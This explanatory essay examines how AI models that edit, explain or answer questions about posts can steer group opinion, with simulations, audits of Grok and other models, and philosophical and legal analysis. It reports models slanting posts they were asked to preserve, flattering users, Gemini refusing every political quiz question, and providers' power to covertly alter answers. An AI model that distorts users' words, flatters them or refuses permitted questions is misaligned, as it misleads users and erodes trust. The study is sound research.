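An AI model may move each person only slightly, but people also influence one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) study what happens when an AI edits or explains the posts people exchange on a social network. They add an AI between the users in a standard model of how groups form opinions, developed by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen.

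Each opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In every round, people form a new opinion by averaging the one they started with and the opinions they see in their neighbours' posts:

new opinion = s × starting opinion + (1 − s) × neighbours' opinions as altered by the AI

Here *s* measures stubbornness, and the neighbours' opinions are themselves a weighted average. In the simplest version, the AI keeps a share *k* of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed opinion *a*:

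altered opinion = k × writer's opinion + (1 − k) × a

Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, influence only each other. On gun control, Ann starts at 0.2 and Ben at 0.6. Each gives their own starting opinion a weight of 30% and the other's posts a weight of 70%. An AI edits every post to improve it, and the edited post gives the writer's opinion a weight of 80% and a fixed opinion of 0.9 a weight of 20%.

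In the first round, Ben's post appears to Ann as 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, so her new opinion is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.66 = 0.52. Ann's original post appears to Ben as 0.34, which lowers his opinion to 0.42. In the next round they post these new opinions, and the AI edits them again.

| | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Round 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Round 2 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
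| Round 3 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Equilibrium with the AI | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Equilibrium without the AI | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Without the AI, Ann and Ben move closer together and their average stays at 0.40. The AI raises that average by 0.16, while editing their two original posts once would have raised it by only 0.10.

The weights explain the difference. Each new opinion is 30% the person's starting opinion, 56% the friend's real opinion (0.7 × 0.8) and 14% the AI's fixed opinion (0.7 × 0.2). The AI has the same effect as an unseen third friend whose opinion is always 0.9. Because Ann and Ben adjust to each other, each also passes the AI's influence on to the other.

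Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that when everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, as it is between friends who affect each other equally, the final shift equals the one-off effect multiplied by

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − k))

For Ann and Ben, this factor is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. It is larger when people are less stubborn. If they gave their starting opinions a weight of only 10%, it would be about 3.2.

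The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, in which up to 60% had a Google model edit their posts. The average opinion on abortion started on the "against" side and moved towards "in favour" as more users adopted the AI. Depending on the settings, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect.

That figure depends heavily on how stubborn people are. In the simple formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − s)/s, where s is the weight people give their starting opinions, so a factor of 8.9 requires s to be about 0.1 or less. The simulations use more complicated curves for the AI's edits, but the same caution applies. Other researchers have checked the original Friedkin–Johnsen model against experiments with people. The version with an AI has so far run only on simulated users, and its authors call for a large study on a real platform.

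### Tilts in edited and explained posts

The simulation's curves come from a test of how models change people's writing. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to draft social media posts from arguments on 13 contested topics, or to improve existing posts on those topics, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Five automated classifiers then scored how strongly each text supported or opposed the topic.

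The models mostly failed to preserve the opinions in the posts. When Gemma 3 edited posts to improve them, it pushed the opinions in favour of every topic tested except atheism. The topics included feminism, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Since the edits favoured both Clinton and Trump, part of the effect may be a tendency to make posts sound more positive about any topic. Models from different companies had broadly similar tilts, so switching models might not help.

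A model's stated opinions only roughly predicted how it edited people's posts, with a correlation of 0.41. When asked about atheism, for example, the models expressed favourable views, but their edits made posts less favourable to it. A provider's model could therefore pass a test for bias in its direct answers and still slant the posts it edits.

The researchers then audited "Explain this post", an X feature that uses Grok to add context to posts. They ran X's published prompt on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each. Grok returned three claims each time, 1,170 in total, and GPT-5.4 classified them. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it.

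Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones by an estimated 24 percentage points. To find the cause, the researchers removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. None of the four singles out abortion, but the third accounted for about 20 of the 24 points. That guideline is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for unapologetically frank. Without it, the remaining tilt was too small to distinguish from chance.

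The audit gives much firmer evidence about cause than the guesses that followed Grok's scandals in 2025, because the researchers changed only one sentence. But the test was small and covered a single topic. The posts dated from 2016, and the researchers used xAI's developer interface instead of the feature on X. They didn't measure whether reading the explanations changed anyone's mind.

Tsirtsis and colleagues think such tilts are probably legal in the European Union. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence votes, and a tool for improving posts isn't intended for that. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess risks to civic debate, but it is unclear whether a slight tilt in edited text would count as such a risk.

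### One opinion for everyone, or one for each user?

The philosopher Dan Williams and the journalist Eric Levitz argue that models draw people towards expert opinion. One reason to expect this is that providers want their models to rely on good sources for factual questions, and people who would never read a scientific review may read a chatbot's summary of one. The opposite prediction is that models will flatter users and adapt to them, so that each person hears a more polished version of what they already thought.

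In Ann and Ben's case, the first prediction corresponds to an AI with the same fixed opinion for everyone. The second corresponds to an AI that pulls each post towards the *reader's* starting opinion. With that AI, Ann ends at 0.34 and Ben at 0.46. Their average stays at 0.40, as it would without any AI, but the gap between them is 0.11 instead of 0.07. A survey that tracked only the average would not show the wider gap. A flattering AI like this has the same effect as making them both more stubborn.

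The shared AI moves both friends in its own direction, but the gap between them is 0.08, slightly wider than without the AI, because its edits weaken their influence on each other. A population could move towards expert opinion and remain just as divided.

The strongest evidence for the first prediction comes from models' output. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five companies' models with 1,039 essays by people who had contributed to New York Times debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility, a position that only two of the nine human writers took.

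Those percentages probably exaggerate the difference between the models and ordinary people, since newspaper editors tend to invite contributors who will disagree. Asking for a variety of essays helped, but each model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. The missing arguments were often narrow or personal. In the cleanliness debate, they included the view that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

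Post-training seems to be part of the cause. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight families for the best ways to tackle climate change, and compared their answers before and after post-training. Post-training narrowed the range of solutions the models mentioned. That could reflect better judgement, if the lost solutions were bad ones, but it also means that fewer options reach the public.

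None of this proves that beliefs are converging. Experts may reject an argument even if every model repeats it. In the British and American trials, people believed more true claims after using a chatbot, which is better evidence that AI moves people towards the experts. But people also believed more true claims after using a search engine. Spiro's study of forecasters, who have good reason to follow accurate advice, found no clear sign that the models had changed their views.

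Evidence for flattery also comes mainly from what models write. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial topics, some by debating a chatbot and others by reading a fixed statement. The participants barely changed their minds, while the chatbot moved substantially towards their views. Both moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. Personal stories were especially likely to prompt a change.

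More recent studies suggest that a chatbot's memory adds to the problem. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models often support users' reasoning even when it violates social norms. It also cites studies by Jain and colleagues and by Kelley and Riedl, in which personalisation made models more agreeable and stored user profiles had the largest effect. People are more willing to return to an agreeable model, so providers have a commercial reason to tolerate this behaviour.

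Grisold and Schneider simulated 50,000 group discussions. Giving a model the user's profile increased its influence when the model agreed or disagreed with the user. Neutral models had more influence in groups of similar people, where members would otherwise mostly have reinforced each other's views. But language models, which may be easier to sway than people, also played the human participants. Grisold and Schneider present the results as hypotheses to test.

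There is little evidence that flattery changes factual beliefs. In the British trial, people who used a version of GPT-4o that supported their existing views ended up no worse informed than people who used the default version. But the sessions lasted under half an hour, so they can't reproduce months of conversation with a model that remembers its user.

Both predictions may be partly right, because a model can flatter someone and still contradict them. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, when users objected to an answer, models usually validated them but kept the original claim. If a model does this on a settled fact, such as who won the 2020 election, users will probably get the same answer in a friendly tone, whatever their politics. On abortion, where no evidence requires the model to contradict anyone, it has more room to adapt its answer to the user.

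## Would concentration be harmful if the answers were mostly right?

Suppose one provider removed the flattery and most of the mistakes from its model, and nearly everyone asked it about disputed questions. Democrats and Republicans would get the same answers about elections, vaccines and wages, and those answers would usually be right. That might be better than having a public that can't agree on basic facts. But it would also give one company more influence over what people believe than any newspaper has had.

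### The case for a shared arbiter

The case for such a model has three premises: models are more accurate than the sources people would otherwise use, people can't check most claims themselves, and shared facts help a democracy.

Whether models are more accurate depends on what they replace. A chatbot is probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise believe a viral post. But people in the British trial learned about as much from a search engine as from a chatbot, and an election office is a safer source for a registration deadline. Models are improving quickly, so the premise may become true of most questions even if it isn't yet.

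People can also check a model less as it becomes more accurate, so its remaining errors do more damage. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) calls this an "accuracy paradox". But checking has to fall a long way to cancel out a large improvement. If a model's error rate drops from 10% to 2% and its users stop checking altogether, they will believe false answers 2% of the time. They were better off before only if they caught more than 80% of the errors. Fewer than half of those who get news from chatbots say they regularly click through to the source, so few people are likely to have been that thorough.

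It is hard to deny that people depend on others for most of what they know. Even John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher best known for defending free debate, wrote in *On Liberty* that for every person who can judge a matter that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine cannot.

However, people who can't check a claim can often still judge who is making it. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept that people have always relied on aids to thinking, such as writing, but worry that chatbots make "source monitoring" harder. This means keeping track of where a claim came from, so as to compare sources and discount bad ones. So although people's dependence on others is a reason to trust somebody, it doesn't follow that everybody has reason to trust the same model. *Authority and Expertise*, a paper in political philosophy, similarly argues that if citizens have reason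 to follow experts, they often have reason to follow different ones.

A country can hardly transfer power peacefully if its citizens can't agree on who won the election. Mill thought that human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that people no longer dispute. But a model can supply shared facts only to people who accept it as a source. People who reject the institutions that certified the 2020 US presidential election could reject a model just as easily.

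The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's work suggests a deeper objection. Peters and colleagues summarise it as the claim that citizens' political agency depends on their epistemic agency, the ability to form, hold and revise beliefs independently. If someone else controls what voters believe, their votes express less of their own judgement. A poll would show the same agreement whether people had reached it by arguing or by all copying one source.

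Even if all three premises hold, they support a shared arbiter only on questions that evidence can settle. They don't support one on abortion, for example, because no one can measure a model's accuracy there without first deciding which side of the debate is right.

### When everyone is wrong together

Suppose 1,001 people vote on yes-or-no questions of fact. Each person is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. About 50 people will get a typical question wrong, but the majority is wrong only if at least 501 do, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10³⁶⁰. This is an example of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

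Now suppose everyone follows a model that is wrong only 2% of the time. Each person makes fewer mistakes than before, but all 1,001 are wrong together on one question in fifty.

Whether this is a bad trade depends on how people use the answers. Someone checking whether two medicines are safe to take together acts alone and should prefer the model. An electorate acts on the majority's opinion, so it would do better with independent voters, even though each is less accurate than the model.

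The majority can inherit the model's errors when just over 47% of people follow it. If 475 of the 1,001 people do, then on a question the model gets wrong, about 26 of the other 526 will also be wrong on their own, which makes a majority of 501. With 490 followers, the majority will almost always be wrong when the model is.

The obvious reply is that real voters aren't independent, because they read the same newspapers and repeat the same myths. If those myths mislead the majority on more than 2% of questions, the electorate would do better to follow the model.

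But even a few independent sources can make the majority much more accurate. Suppose the 1,001 people divide evenly among three newspapers, each of which is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong on only 0.7% of questions, which is still a lower error rate than the model's. Real newspapers share sources and so make some of the same mistakes, but chatbots from different companies also share many errors.

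Unlike a crowd, a provider can correct an error for all its users at once. But somebody has to notice the error first, and that is less likely when everyone has learned the same wrong answer. Mill thought human judgement deserved trust only because people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and only while they keep the means to do so.

### Mill's "dead dogma"

Mill gave four reasons for letting people hear opinions that most others reject:

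- The rejected opinion may be true.
- If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth.
- People who never hear a true opinion challenged will hold it as a prejudice, with little idea of the grounds for it.
- In time they may lose even its meaning and repeat words that no longer affect how they think or act.

An accurate model greatly weakens the first two reasons but not the others. Suppose a woman has learned from a chatbot that vaccines don't cause autism but has no idea how researchers know. If a friend shows her a persuasive chart suggesting that they do, she may have no answer to it. Mill called such a belief a "dead dogma" and warned that beliefs of this kind tend to give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument".

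Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how people might come to hold beliefs like this. They distinguish delegating an inquiry from offloading the belief itself. Someone who asks a model for the arguments about a policy and then decides for herself has only delegated the inquiry. She has offloaded the belief if she accepts a claim mainly because the model endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the model keeps affirming it. In a full case, she also acts on the belief, and it continues to guide her long after the conversation.

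A single belief taken from a chatbot can lead to many others. If a man lets a chatbot decide which news outlets are reliable and then believes whatever those outlets report, the chatbot has influenced his views on subjects he never asked it about. People already ask chatbots whether a source is reliable.

The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. People also believe doctors and teachers without being able to reproduce their reasoning. Guingrich and colleagues argue that AI is different because a model composes a claim instead of passing on a belief that somebody holds. That difference may not matter much to a patient who can't assess the reasons given by either a doctor or a model. The larger change is that so many people would rely on the same few models for their beliefs.

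Mill's argument is hard to apply to chatbots because he was mainly writing about governments and majorities that silence people, which chatbots don't do. But a chatbot can leave things out, and Mill considered the "quiet suppression" of half the truth a greater evil than open conflict between its parts. A one-sided verdict from a source that everyone trusts could have a similar effect.

A model can also help with the problem by arguing the other side whenever a user asks. Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who really believed them, but if a truth had no opponents left, he wanted people to invent some and give them the best arguments available. He praised Socrates' habit of questioning people until they saw that they didn't understand their own opinions, and regretted that modern education had nothing like it. A well-designed chatbot could do this for millions of people,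 although many would never ask it to. It might also miss some arguments, as the models did when researchers compared their essays with those of human writers.

Mill called the loss of understanding that comes with agreement on the truth "no trifling drawback", but he thought the benefit outweighed it. For settled facts, his argument is therefore a weak reason to oppose a shared arbiter, but it is a reason to change how a model answers. An answer that Biden won in 2020, for example, should include the courts' reasons for rejecting the claims of fraud.

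### Expert and boss

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

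Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund argues that the justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable views exclude Nazism, for example, but include many that are simply mistaken. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, that wouldn't justify forcing atheists to obey laws based on Catholic doctrine.

Accuracy still matters in this theory. If only fairness mattered, a country could choose its laws by flipping a coin. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict can bind people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth.

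The economist Bryan Caplan, who wants economists to have more say over policy, had already challenged this view in a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, he wrote that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". In *The Bossy Majority*, he added that majorities also boss people around, for example when they vote for a tariff that consumers must pay. Estlund agreed about majorities in *On Bosses*, and said that bosses can be legitimate, but not just because they know best. Caplan is right that majority rule also needs a justification, but this doesn't show that expertise provides one.

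In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund also points out that educated people may share some trait that distorts their moral judgement and that nobody has thought to control for. Likewise, a model could pass every test of accuracy and still have a slant that no test measures. Citizens could reasonably doubt its right to decide for them, even if it turned out to have no slant.

But chatbots mostly give advice, which nobody has to follow. Estlund's theory supports this reply, since he says that people forming opinions about justice may use "whatever sources and methods we think best". His argument therefore gives no reason to object when someone asks ChatGPT about the minimum wage. But it applies when an institution turns a model's answer into a decision, as the Iowa school district did when it used ChatGPT to screen library books. Parents there could fairly ask what gave the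 model authority over the library, and it would not be enough to answer that the model is usually right.

Advice can also be a form of power. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. By that definition, an adviser with a billion listeners is powerful even if it can't give orders. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. Models also remove options when they refuse requests, and Lazar argues that providers are then using them to govern people, even if the providers also have good safety reasons.

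Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects each person, how much of their life it covers and how many people it reaches. Ordinary chatbot answers seem to have modest effects on each person, but they cover almost every subject and reach a huge audience. Small effects can decide a vote when voters are almost evenly divided. If 10 million people split 5,005,000 to 4,995,000, the result reverses when 5,001 people on the larger side, about 0.05% of all voters, change their minds.

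Lazar doesn't think power is necessarily bad, and newspapers and teachers have it too. But someone who holds a lot of power over many people owes them a justification, and "it's only advice" is a weak justification if the advice could decide an election.

### Power that the owner never uses

Pettit, a political philosopher, has an objection that would apply even if the owner of a model never misused it. On his view, a person is unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in her choices at will, whether or not he ever does. Pettit calls this domination. The standard example is an enslaved man with a kind owner. The man may do as he likes every day of his life, but only because his owner allows it.

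The owner of a widely trusted model could have similar power, though much less of it. If he can change an answer without anyone's approval and users can't detect the change, they get honest answers only as long as he chooses to provide them. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so in his view the owner's unchecked ability to manipulate people wrongs them even if he never uses it. The 2025 edits to Grok showed how quickly someone can change a model's answers, although users noticed the clumsiest edits.

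Unlike an enslaved person, who can't leave, a chatbot user can switch to a rival in seconds. That protects her only if a good rival exists and she can tell that something has changed.

Critics such as the philosopher Gerald Gaus object that Pettit's theory implies people are unfree because of possibilities so remote that they barely feel them. Any passing driver could swerve and hit a pedestrian, but it would be odd to say that drivers dominate pedestrians. One answer is that the driver can't do this at will, because he would probably go to prison. On this view, domination depends on how easily someone could interfere and get away with it. The publisher of a printed dictionary has little of this power because readers can compare editions, while an AI provider has far more because it can alter private answers within minutes.

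People who reject Pettit's theory can still worry that the owner will eventually use his power. If, for illustration, the chance of that were 2% a year, it would be about one in three over 20 years. Even a small yearly risk adds up when nothing prevents the owner, or whoever buys the company from him, from using that power.

### One perfect model, or five

The four arguments are easier to separate if accuracy stays fixed and only ownership changes. In the first case, there is a single model that is right about every question that has a right answer, and its owner can change it at will. In the second, there are five such models, each with a separate owner.

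| Argument | One perfect model, unconstrained owner | Five equally perfect models, separate owners |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Fails unless the owner alters an answer | Fails |
| Lost understanding | Survives, but is outweighed on Mill's own view | The same |
| Legitimacy | Survives where institutions defer to the model, or where its influence lacks a justification | Survives where institutions defer to a model, but each owner has less influence |
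| Domination | Survives | Much weaker if people compare answers |

Domination is the most serious objection to the single perfect model. The model stays accurate only as long as its owner wants it to, so its accuracy doesn't protect its users. If the owner altered one answer, users would have no equally good source to check it against, and the model's record of accuracy would make them more likely to believe it.

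Altering answers would be harder if the models had five owners. If one owner changed an answer, it would conflict with the other four, and a journalist who compared them could expose the change. Most users wouldn't need to compare answers themselves, as long as some people did so regularly and the public heard about it. A provider that lost users every time someone caught it would have much less freedom to alter its answers.

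Competition would do little for users' understanding, however. A user could ask any of five perfect models whether vaccines cause autism and accept the correct answer, that they don't, without learning why. Each provider would still have to design its model to explain the evidence and raise objections. Having more models to choose from also wouldn't make it legitimate for a school district to let one decide which books to remove.

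Real models make mistakes, so shared error is again a problem. Suppose each of the five is wrong on 2% of questions. If their errors are independent, at least three will be wrong together on only about one question in 13,000. If half of each model's errors are common to all five, the figure is about one in 100. Today's models share many of their errors, even though separate companies make them.

Separate owners can also come under the same pressure. Roman republicans distinguished *dominium*, domination by private parties, from *imperium*, domination by the state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Competition among five companies reduces the first danger, but a government that could order all five to change an answer would have the same power as the single unconstrained owner. Missouri's attorney general threatened four companies at once over how their chatbots had ranked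 Trump.

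## How do courts and broadcasters settle disputed facts?

Politicians put pressure on judges and newsrooms long before Missouri's attorney general threatened four AI companies. Over time, courts and broadcasters have acquired rules that limit this pressure and restrain their own power. Eight questions help to compare them with chatbots:

- Which disputes may the arbiter take?
- Who gets a hearing?
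- What counts as evidence?
- How strong must the evidence be?
- Does the arbiter give reasons?
- Who can appeal?
- How does it correct its errors?
- Who can remove it or put pressure on it?

A chatbot will answer questions about almost any dispute, but only the person asking can present their side. Its provider rarely specifies how strong the evidence must be before the model gives a verdict, and people on the other side can't appeal because they never see the answer.

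### A lawsuit over an election

In November 2020, Donald Trump's candidates for the Electoral College in Nevada asked a state judge to overturn Joe Biden's 33,596-vote victory there. The judge could hear the case because Nevada law lets defeated candidates contest an election, but he had no power to rule on who won Arizona.

The hearing was adversarial, so each side presented its own evidence and attacked the other's. Witnesses gave sworn statements, and lawyers for both sides could question them. This method tends to expose weak evidence because each side has a strong reason to look for it in the other's case. One expert for Trump's side relied on a survey but couldn't identify the source of its data, and the judge gave his work little weight.

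Trump's side had the burden of proof, so it would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. The judge found that it hadn't proved its case "under any standard of proof". He gave his reasons in a 35-page decision, which the Nevada Supreme Court unanimously upheld four days later.

Courts have several standards of proof because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a claim is true with probability p. Wrongly accepting it does harm A, and wrongly rejecting it does harm R. Accepting the claim does less harm on average when (1 − p) × A is smaller than p × R, or in other words when

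p > A / (A + R)

| Standard of proof | Typical use in the US | Harm of wrongly accepting the claim, compared with wrongly rejecting it | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | Equal | Over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Fraud, some election contests | Three times as great | Over 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | Ten times as great | Over 91% |

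Courts define the two higher standards in words, so the percentages in those rows are only illustrations. Different standards can produce different verdicts on the same events. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, and a civil jury found him responsible for the deaths in 1997. The civil jury saw some new evidence, but it also needed less proof.

Appeals mostly correct errors of law. Appeal judges usually accept a trial court's findings of fact unless those findings are clearly wrong, because they didn't hear the witnesses. Federal judges can serve for life, and Congress can remove them only through impeachment and can't cut their pay, which makes it hard to punish a judge for an unpopular ruling. But politicians choose federal judges, and in many states, including Nevada, judges have to win elections.

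### Questions that courts leave alone

Judges can accept some facts without evidence, which lawyers call judicial notice. *Article II. Judicial Notice (Rule 201)* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires that the fact not be open to reasonable dispute, either because people in the area generally know it or because anyone can readily check it in sources "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". The judge's personal knowledge of a fact isn't enough, as the legal summary *§ 44.07 Key Points* explains. The certified vote totals from 2020 would probably pass this test, while a claim that a $15 minimum wage costs jobs would fail it.

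Parties can object to judicial notice. In a civil case, the jury must accept a judicially noticed fact as conclusive, but in a criminal case, jurors may accept it but "are not required to do so", according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *2.4 Judicial Notice*.

Rule 201 covers only facts about the case itself, such as whether it was dark when two cars collided. It doesn't cover the general claims about the world that judges use to decide what the law should be, which *Why Trial Lawyers Should Take Greater Notice of Rule 201* (Notter, 2025) calls "legislative" facts. In 1958, for example, the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors call a man's wife to testify against him, partly because such testimony would "be likely to destroy almost any marriage". No rule required the justices to produce evidence for that claim. Courts are therefore more careful about the facts of a case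 than about the broad social questions that people often ask chatbots.

Federal courts also leave some disputes to elected politicians under the political question doctrine. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), voters complained that legislators in North Carolina and Maryland had drawn electoral districts to favour their own parties. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal courts couldn't decide how much of this was too much. The majority accepted that the maps were highly partisan, but thought any limit would depend on an idea of fairness that the Constitution doesn't supply. The dissenters replied that lower courts had already found workable limits. Judges have still ruled repeatedly on some questions of value, such as abortion, but they have to present those rulings as interpretations of the law.

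A judgment normally binds only the parties to the case. Trump's candidates in Nevada couldn't bring the same case again, but any other Nevadan was still free to say that Trump had won. Higher courts' rulings on points of law bind lower courts, but their findings of fact in one case don't bind lower courts in a case between other people.

These limits make court rulings narrower than they may sound. In December 2020 the US Supreme Court threw out Texas's attempt to overturn the results in four other states without ruling on the fraud claims. It found that Texas had no legal stake in how those states ran their elections. The Nevada judge examined such claims, but only for Nevada. A chatbot that tells users "the courts found no fraud" blurs the difference between rejecting fraud claims and not ruling on them, even though it is right about who won.

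The Nevada case took only three weeks because the Electoral College was about to vote, but most cases have no such deadline. The British green-energy entrepreneur Dale Vince fought the Daily Mail for three years over a page that misleadingly showed his picture next to a headline about a "sex pest" donor. He won damages only on appeal (Tobitt, 2026, *Dale Vince wins damages on appeal over 'unfair' Daily Mail headline juxtaposition*).

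In England, the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal bill as well as their own. Tobitt (2026), in *Second 'overwhelming victory' for Mail publisher in Harry privacy case*, reported that Prince Harry and others who had lost to the Mail's publisher must pay it higher costs than usual. Those claimants are wealthy, and the risk of paying the other side's costs deters people with less money even more. In the US, criminal defendants who can't afford a lawyer have a right to one, but people in most civil cases don't.

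### What a model could take from the courts

Judicial notice may be the most useful idea for a provider to copy. Its model could give a plain verdict when a claim passes the test in Rule 201, and otherwise set out the evidence. Because the rule requires only that a fact be beyond reasonable dispute, the model could state who won the 2020 election even though millions of people disagree. Someone would still have to decide which sources nobody can reasonably question, and the two sides often disagree about that.

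Courts don't let judges settle disputed facts from personal knowledge, and a model that answers from its training alone raises a similar problem, because the user can't tell where the claim came from. A provider could require its model to cite a source that the user can open for every verdict on a disputed question.

Providers could publish a standard of proof, too. If a company thought that wrongly calling a question settled was four times as bad as wrongly calling it open, its model should give a verdict only when the claim has more than an 80% chance of being true. The threshold works only if the model's confidence is reliable. The models in Spiro's forecasting study predicted "yes" too often. If a model's confidence is 10 points too high, a claim with a 71% chance of being true will pass an 80% threshold.

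A judge's written reasons inform the reader, and a higher court can overturn the judgment if they don't support it. A model can easily write reasons too, but its answer isn't subject to this kind of review, and the reasons may not describe what actually produced the answer.

No provider could hold an adversarial hearing for every question. A second model could argue for the absent side within seconds, but it would probably share some of the first model's errors, and it wouldn't have the documents and memories a real opponent would bring. Hearings are more practical for disputes that come up constantly, because one hearing could improve millions of answers. For example, before deciding how its model should answer questions about whether a war is a genocide, a provider could hear lawyers and historians from both sides, then publish its decision with reasons.

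Appeals have a similar problem of scale. If a provider answered a billion questions a day and users challenged one answer in 10,000, it would receive 100,000 appeals a day. People can already sue over some false answers, mainly for defamation, but a lawsuit is a very slow way to correct a chatbot.

A court judgment has a narrow effect, and this is the hardest feature to reproduce in an AI model. A judge who gets the facts of a car crash wrong has wronged the people in that case, but a mistake in a popular model's default answer reaches everyone who asks the question.

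### The Fairness Doctrine

Broadcasters resemble AI providers more than courts do in that they reach millions of people at once. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied the Fairness Doctrine to every licensed radio and television station. Stations had to cover issues of public importance and do so fairly, which meant including contrasting views. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* gives nuclear plants and workers' rights as examples. Stations could choose the format and the speakers, and they didn't have to give the two sides equal time. A separate "equal time" rule applied only to candidates for office.

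A related rule covered personal attacks. In 1964 a preacher on WGCB, a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, attacked the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book criticizing Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free airtime to reply, the station refused, and the FCC took his side. The station's owner challenged the rules in court as a violation of free speech.

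In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC's fairness rules, mainly because broadcast frequencies are scarce. Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so the government has to license broadcasters, and more people want licences than there are frequencies. The Court reasoned that a licence holder therefore uses a public resource that others can't, and the government may ask for something in return. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Fairness Doctrine* describes the Court's conclusion that the public's right to hear diverse views outweighed the broadcasters' right to express their own.

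The Reagan Library's *Fairness Doctrine* traces the policy to a different worry, that NBC, ABC and CBS could use their control of the audience to set a biased agenda. That resembles today's worry about a few AI providers, but it isn't the argument that won in court. Five years after *Red Lion*, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers, despite extensive arguments that a few companies owned most of the press. Chatbots don't need a broadcast frequency, so an American fairness rule for AI would need a justification other than the one in *Red Lion*.

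The Court had left itself room to reconsider if the doctrine turned out to reduce the amount and quality of coverage. In a 1985 report, the FCC concluded that it did. Stations that aired a controversial programme risked complaints, legal fees and demands for free airtime. They seldom got into trouble for avoiding the subject, because the FCC rarely enforced the doctrine's requirement to cover controversial issues. One exception came in 1976, when it ruled against a West Virginia station that had ignored the local dispute over strip mining.

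The FCC's evidence for this chilling effect came largely from broadcasters, who had an interest in getting rid of the doctrine. In a 1997 paper, the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that news and talk formats grew sharply after the repeal, especially on AM radio. This fits the FCC's account, but talk radio might have grown anyway, because music was moving to FM and national talk shows were getting cheaper to distribute. The growth also doesn't show that listeners heard more than one side. The doctrine probably discouraged some coverage, but nobody has measured how much.

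Congress tried to write the fairness doctrine into law in June 1987, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, according to a history from the Federalist Society. Two months later the FCC abolished the doctrine in a case about a television station in Syracuse, New York, which had run advertisements for a nuclear plant without covering the opposing view. An appeals court upheld the abolition in 1989 but didn't decide whether the doctrine had violated the First Amendment, as *Fairness Doctrine (Historical Development And Update)* explains.

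A fairness rule for AI could have the same chilling effect. If a regulator could punish a provider for a one-sided answer but not for a refusal, the provider would have good reason to make its model refuse. Even without such a law, Gemini refused every question in Brookings's political quizzes. A rule could also penalise refusals, but the FCC found it much easier to judge a programme that a station had aired than to object to one it hadn't made.

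### "Due" impartiality in Britain

In the UK, the *Communications Act 2003* still requires the regulator Ofcom to ensure that news on television and radio "is presented with due impartiality". Newspapers have no such obligation.

Ofcom's Broadcasting Code (2019) requires news on any subject to be duly accurate and duly impartial. Other programmes must be impartial about political controversies and public policy. On major controversies, a broadcaster must include a wide range of significant views in the same programme or in others clearly linked to it. Outside the news, presenters may give their own opinions if other views get an adequate hearing. A channel's owners and managers may not use it to express their own opinions.

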